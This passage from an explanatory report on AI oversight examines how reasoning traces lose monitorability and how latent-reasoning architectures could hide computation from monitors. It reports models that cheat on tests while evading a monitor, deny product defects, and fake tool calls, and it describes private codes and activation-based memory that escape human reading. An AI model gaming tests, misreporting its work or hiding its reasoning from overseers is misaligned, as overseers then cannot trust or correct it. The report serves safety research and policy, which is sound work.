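Developers can reduce training pressure on traces by not grading them and by checking automatically that no grader does so by mistake. This prevents direct damage to traces but doesn't restore information they have already lost. Developers can also reward the model when a monitor judges it correctly, but Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which this brought only limited and inconsistent gains. This approach also requires developers to know in advance which kinds of misbehavior to look for.

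Anwar and colleagues instead reward traces that help to predict the model's own output. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$ with $|o_i|$ tokens. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

The first term measures how likely the output is after its own trace, and the second measures how likely it is on average across traces for the same prompt. Suppose the shop agent writes two traces, and only one contains the plan to change the test. If a one-token command to edit the test has a probability of 0.8 after the trace with the plan and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$. If both traces contain only "make the test pass", the command is equally likely after either, and the reward is zero.

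A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which a harmless phrase stands for a particular output. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the others. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) emphasize that training involves no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

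The researchers tried the method on a small coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor and on the customer-support model that denied defects. The last row of the table follows from the two above it. For the support model, the first and last rows count only runs in which the product had a defect.

| | Coding model, before | After | Support model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
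| Cheats or denies a defect | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these cases that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected cases, as a share of the runs counted | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

False alarms for the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty against private codes, the monitor caught more of the cheating (54.5%) but also flagged 20.1% of the honest runs.

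Much of the improvement came from better behavior rather than more honest accounts of bad behavior. The coding model's share of correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because it more often wrote the kind of trace that had led to correct code even before the training. The better behavior is welcome, but it makes it harder to judge how well the method works against silent misbehavior alone.

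For the model with shortened traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability. It also helped models with undamaged traces. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe replies, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The method sometimes made traces about twice as long, which would fill an agent's context window sooner.

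The reward doesn't require a trace to reveal the agent's motives, because a trace that merely states the output predicts it perfectly. "I will change the test" would help a monitor stop the shop agent, but wouldn't show why the agent chose to cheat. Anwar and colleagues tested models that they or others had deliberately made less monitorable. They leave open whether the gains would survive further training or carry over to stronger agents that became hard to monitor without anyone intending it.

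### Can ordinary reinforcement learning help?

Reinforcement learning does not always make traces less informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that training on problems with checkable answers can improve monitorability even when the training does not directly reward it. A plausible reason is that such training makes models reason for longer, which gives a monitor more to read. In December 2025, OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not meaningfully reduce monitorability.

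Astra shows that this finding may not hold for the next model. Whether reinforcement learning helps seems to depend on what it rewards and how much the model needs its trace for the task. A developer could check this by running the same monitoring tests at several points in training, so that an unwanted change can be caught before the model is finished.

Overseers can also recover some evidence from a finished model. Increasing reasoning effort restored much of Astra's lost monitorability, and follow-up questions helped with earlier models. Both methods require extra computation, and neither prevents a model from doing a short task without writing a trace.

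No remedy tested so far reduces a model's ability to reason without writing the steps down. OpenAI is looking into monitors that read a model's activations, and into defenses against harm that requires no written reasoning. It has also promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit, which it has not specified, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior in training carries over to new situations.

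## Denser forms of memory that people cannot read

Training and scaling can make traces less informative while an agent still uses text as its memory. Developers can also replace the text with a denser form of memory. The shop agent needed 60 forward passes to write its 60-token note about refunds, and the note takes up room in the context window for as long as the agent keeps it. A vector of activations can hold far more information than a word, and the model already produces one at every step.

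### How much a token can carry

A choice among $|V|$ possible tokens carries at most $\log_2|V|$ bits. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the depth calculations, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. Its last layer produces a vector of 1,152 numbers, which usually take 16 bits each:

$$\log_2 262{,}144=18\text{ bits},\qquad 1{,}152\times16=18{,}432\text{ bits}.$$

The vector is 1,024 times as large as the token. A standard transformer uses it to choose the next token and then discards it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model then has to use tokens to describe its intermediate results or work them out again.

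But a vector holds less usable information than its raw size allows, because most of the possible vectors never occur and later layers ignore many small differences between those that do. Wang and colleagues add random noise to the vectors during training so that their model does not depend on tiny differences. The 18 bits are also only a maximum, since text with a perplexity of 8 carries an average of 3 bits per token. And the vector cannot contain a fact that is in neither the text nor the weights. It mainly saves work by holding results that the model would otherwise have to write down or recompute.

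### Feeding activations back

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, replaces some written reasoning with latent reasoning. After reading the question, the model feeds its last vector back into the first layer for a number of steps instead of choosing tokens, then writes its answer in ordinary text. An overseer sees the question and the answer but none of the steps in between. Training adjusts the vectors directly to make them more useful to later steps, so they don't have to match the meanings of words.

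A full-bandwidth transformer keeps the words and feeds back a vector as well:

1. The last layer produces a vector $h_{t-1}$, and the software uses it to choose a token, as usual.
2. The model combines the vector with $e_t$, the list of numbers that represents the chosen token:

$$u_t=W^Hh_{t-1}\odot\sigma(W^Ge_t).$$

3. The result, $u_t$, enters the first layer in place of $e_t$.

Here $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned tables of weights, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. So the token controls how much of each entry of the transformed vector is kept.

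This feedback makes training harder. A standard transformer can train on all the tokens of a text at once, but here each token depends on the finished vector of the previous token. Wang and colleagues therefore run the model over the same text two or three times, and each run uses the vectors from the previous run, shifted by one token. To limit the extra computation, they do this only in the last quarter of the original training. In one experiment, a model trained with at most two runs became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three runs for 3% of the training fixed this.

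The table shows scores for models with about a billion weights, after further training to follow instructions. The last two columns come from the same full-bandwidth model, trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
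| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38.6% to 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

For MBPP, the lower figure in the first column comes from a standard model trained on 200 billion tokens.

Turning the feedback on, without changing the weights, raised the scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. The model then scored higher in mathematics, but not in programming, than a standard model trained on 2.5 times as much text. Its training took about 1.5 times as much computation as an ordinary run on 400 billion tokens, so part of its lead over the standard 400-billion-token model may come from the extra computation. In use, the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

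Before instruction training, the model also often wrote shorter traces with the feedback on. The effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the training examples came from models that had to write everything down. Raschka notes that the experiment does not show whether the shorter traces were less faithful.

Wang and colleagues state that their design does not change how the depth of the whole computation grows, while Sheffield and colleagues expect it to greatly increase opaque serial depth, the length of the longest path of computation that does not pass through readable text. Both are right. The model still makes one forward pass per token, so total depth grows as before. But the vector now carries results past the readable token, so the longest opaque path grows with every token the model writes, as it does in other latent reasoning.

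The text and the weights still determine these vectors, so a developer can rebuild them from a saved transcript, though people cannot read the result. In a test on four responses, three runs over the text recovered the cached keys and values with an error of about 1.2%.

Newer designs feed back more than the last layer's vector. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a vector from a deep intermediate layer worked better than one from the last layer. Their design lets every layer read the previous token's results from its own depth and all deeper layers. In a model with 4 billion weights, this raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more computation per token. A smaller version did as well as a standard model trained on 38% more text. Xiong and colleagues list nine earlier designs that carry activations from one token to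 the next, seven of them from 2026.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs its layers more than once before it writes a token, a method also called recurrent depth. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers. The activations go through all 22 layers twice before the model chooses a token. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model with the layer weights of a 22-layer one.

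Looping reduces the memory needed for a model's weights. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers, and the key-value cache is just as large, so the saving in computing power per prompt that Fortune (2026) reported is less direct. A September 2026 study that Raschka summarizes estimated that looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation than standard ones to predict text equally well.

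Looping helps a model use information more than it helps the model store it. In another experiment, looping barely changed how much information a model memorized but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems. A model from 2025 lets its operator choose the number of loops at run time. Its common-sense score stopped improving after about eight loops, while its scores in school mathematics and programming kept rising.

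With two loops, the opaque serial depth roughly doubles, but the model still has to write a token before it can continue. A change to the cache could remove that limit by letting an early loop read what a later loop stored for the previous token. Results could then pass from token to token in activations, and the depth would grow with the length of the text, according to Sheffield and colleagues.

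### What is known about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Raschka thought this highly likely but found no official confirmation, and Gizmodo noted that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it. Pachocki said the computation depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

That rules out hundreds of loops per token, but a model could reach twice GPT-4's depth either by looping or by having more ordinary layers. The comparison with GPT-4 may also understate the recent increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that ordinary scaling increases depth by 22% a year, and at that rate depth would double in about three and a half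 years.

Critics object mainly to what could follow. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that, if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations instead of words. In reactions collected in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Greenblatt accepted that Astra's looping seemed limited but feared that OpenAI would scale it up until the model reasoned almost entirely in activations. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence. Alex Mallen added that outsiders would find it harder to know whether OpenAI was being safe, and that companies would have to sacrifice a lot to return to text once their agents had learned to communicate in activations.

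Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. The researcher xuan compared limited looping to adding more layers and would have been more worried by something like 100 forward passes per token. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called Pachocki's clarification "great news" but still urged companies to go no further. Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, wrote that the day a leading company trains a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest in the current era of AI, but that it had not yet come.

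Pachocki's figure supports the milder view of Astra, but the worry about later models remains, because the number of loops can be easy to raise and OpenAI has not published a limit on depth.

### Compressed contexts and changing weights

An agent could also replace its old text with vectors. Suppose a developer trains a second network to turn the 5,280 tokens of the shop job into 100 vectors, and rewards it when the agent's model answers questions about the job from the vectors as it would from the full text. The harness then deletes the text and gives the model the vectors. If each vector takes as much cache as a token does in GLM-5.2, the cache shrinks from 0.47 GB to 9 MB. DeepSeek-V4 uses a milder form of compression that merges cache entries but keeps the text available, and this has already worked in tests.

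The harness could save such vectors to disk and load them in a later session, or pass them to another agent. Sheffield and colleagues find stored vectors somewhat less worrying than Coconut because the model reads them back less often, though they also add opaque depth with every session.

A model can also store what it reads in its weights. In test-time training, the software measures how well the model predicted a stretch of text, then adjusts some weights to improve the prediction. The text can then leave the context and still influence later answers. The weights take up the same space however much the model has read, which makes the method attractive for long jobs. In newer versions, the original training also prepares the model to make useful updates. Sheffield and colleagues consider these versions more worrying because training directly rewards the model for storing information in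 a form that people can't read.

| Design | What persists | For how long | What an overseer can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Cache entries for the vectors used as thoughts | Until the context ends | The question and the answer |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Cache entries that include the effects of the feedback | Until the context ends | Every token, but not what the vectors add |
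| Looped layers | Cache entries from each loop | Until the context ends | Every token, with more hidden computation between tokens |
| Compressed context or vector memory | Vectors in place of text | Until someone deletes them | The original text, if someone kept it |
| Weight updates during use | Changed weights | Until someone resets them | The text behind the updates, if someone logged it |

### The case for keeping memory in text

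For *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report from May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the research on overseeing AI. They conclude that current oversight depends on properties that AI systems happen to have and may well lose. One is that agents store memories and communicate in text. They warn that vector memory and weight updates between sessions could undermine oversight, and UK AISI adds that reasoning in hidden states would severely weaken current monitoring.

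If the shop agent's note about refunds is stored as text, a programmer can correct it before the next call, a monitor can search it during the job, and an investigator can read it a month later. A different model can also use it, whereas stored vectors generally work only with the model they were made for. If the memory is in the weights instead, the developer has to ask whether safety tests of the earlier weights still apply.

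Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' traces. He argues that with extensive hidden reasoning, the agents that faked tool calls in their transcripts could have invented a much more elaborate false story without any sign in their traces that they were making it up.

Keeping memory in text makes training less efficient. On the figures above, a developer who rejects feedback between tokens might need 38% more training text to match a small model that has it, and one who rejects looping might need somewhat more training computation. These increases are substantial but hardly prohibitive. However, experiments with models of a few billion weights can't show how large the increases would be at the frontier, where they could be greater. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the resulting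 coordination problem, in which all developers might benefit if everyone kept readable designs, but each may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't.

### Could tools that read activations replace text?

If researchers could read vectors as easily as words, there would be much less reason to insist on text. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, hopes to combine trace monitoring with monitors that directly access a network's internals. There is some evidence that this can work. Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations at filler dots, and Engels and colleagues could interpret much of what DiffusionGemma passed between its revisions. Natural language autoencoders go further by training one network to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description.

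Taylor and colleagues call such methods a promising backstop. Developers already use simple probes in some products, but more advanced tools are not ready for broad use where safety depends on them. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that these tools will fully replace readable traces and expect the tools to work less well as models grow. Even a good reconstruction would not prove that a description means what it seems to mean, because the two networks could develop a private code.

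The successes also came from favorable cases. Brauer and colleagues knew which atomic numbers to look for, and DiffusionGemma's vectors were mixtures of ordinary tokens. A probe finds only what someone has trained it to detect, whereas an investigator who reads text can come across a plan nobody thought to look for. A model that reasons mostly in activations may also develop concepts people have no words for.

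Developers can also read activations without giving up text. Both methods work on a standard transformer, where investigators can compare what the model wrote with what they infer from its activations. The tools are therefore a good reason to examine activations as well as text, but so far a weak reason to remove the text.

### Disclosing architecture and depth

The dispute over Astra was hard to settle because outsiders had a news report, a few posts and one comparison with a model whose own depth is secret. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies to do three things:

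- Report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and have outsiders verify it. Companies should also disclose whether agents store memories or communicate in activations.
- Publish evidence about how architecture and training affect monitorability, and let outside experts check it and run their own tests, for example every six months.
- Publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

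Outsiders could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without necessarily seeing the architecture. Companies could also state depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated in the same way. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 has a similar form, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

Important changes can have little effect on depth figures. Redwood Research warns that agents could exchange parts of their key-value caches, and so communicate in a form people can't read, with only a small increase in depth.

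*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to traces and publish four indicators, covering how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much the traces help monitors detect it. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

A comment in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that commitments should cover both architecture and measured monitorability, because monitoring tests alone would make a model look safer than it is. Reporting depth alone may not be enough either. If OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause the decline in Astra's monitorability, reporting the model's depth would not have warned anyone of the decline.
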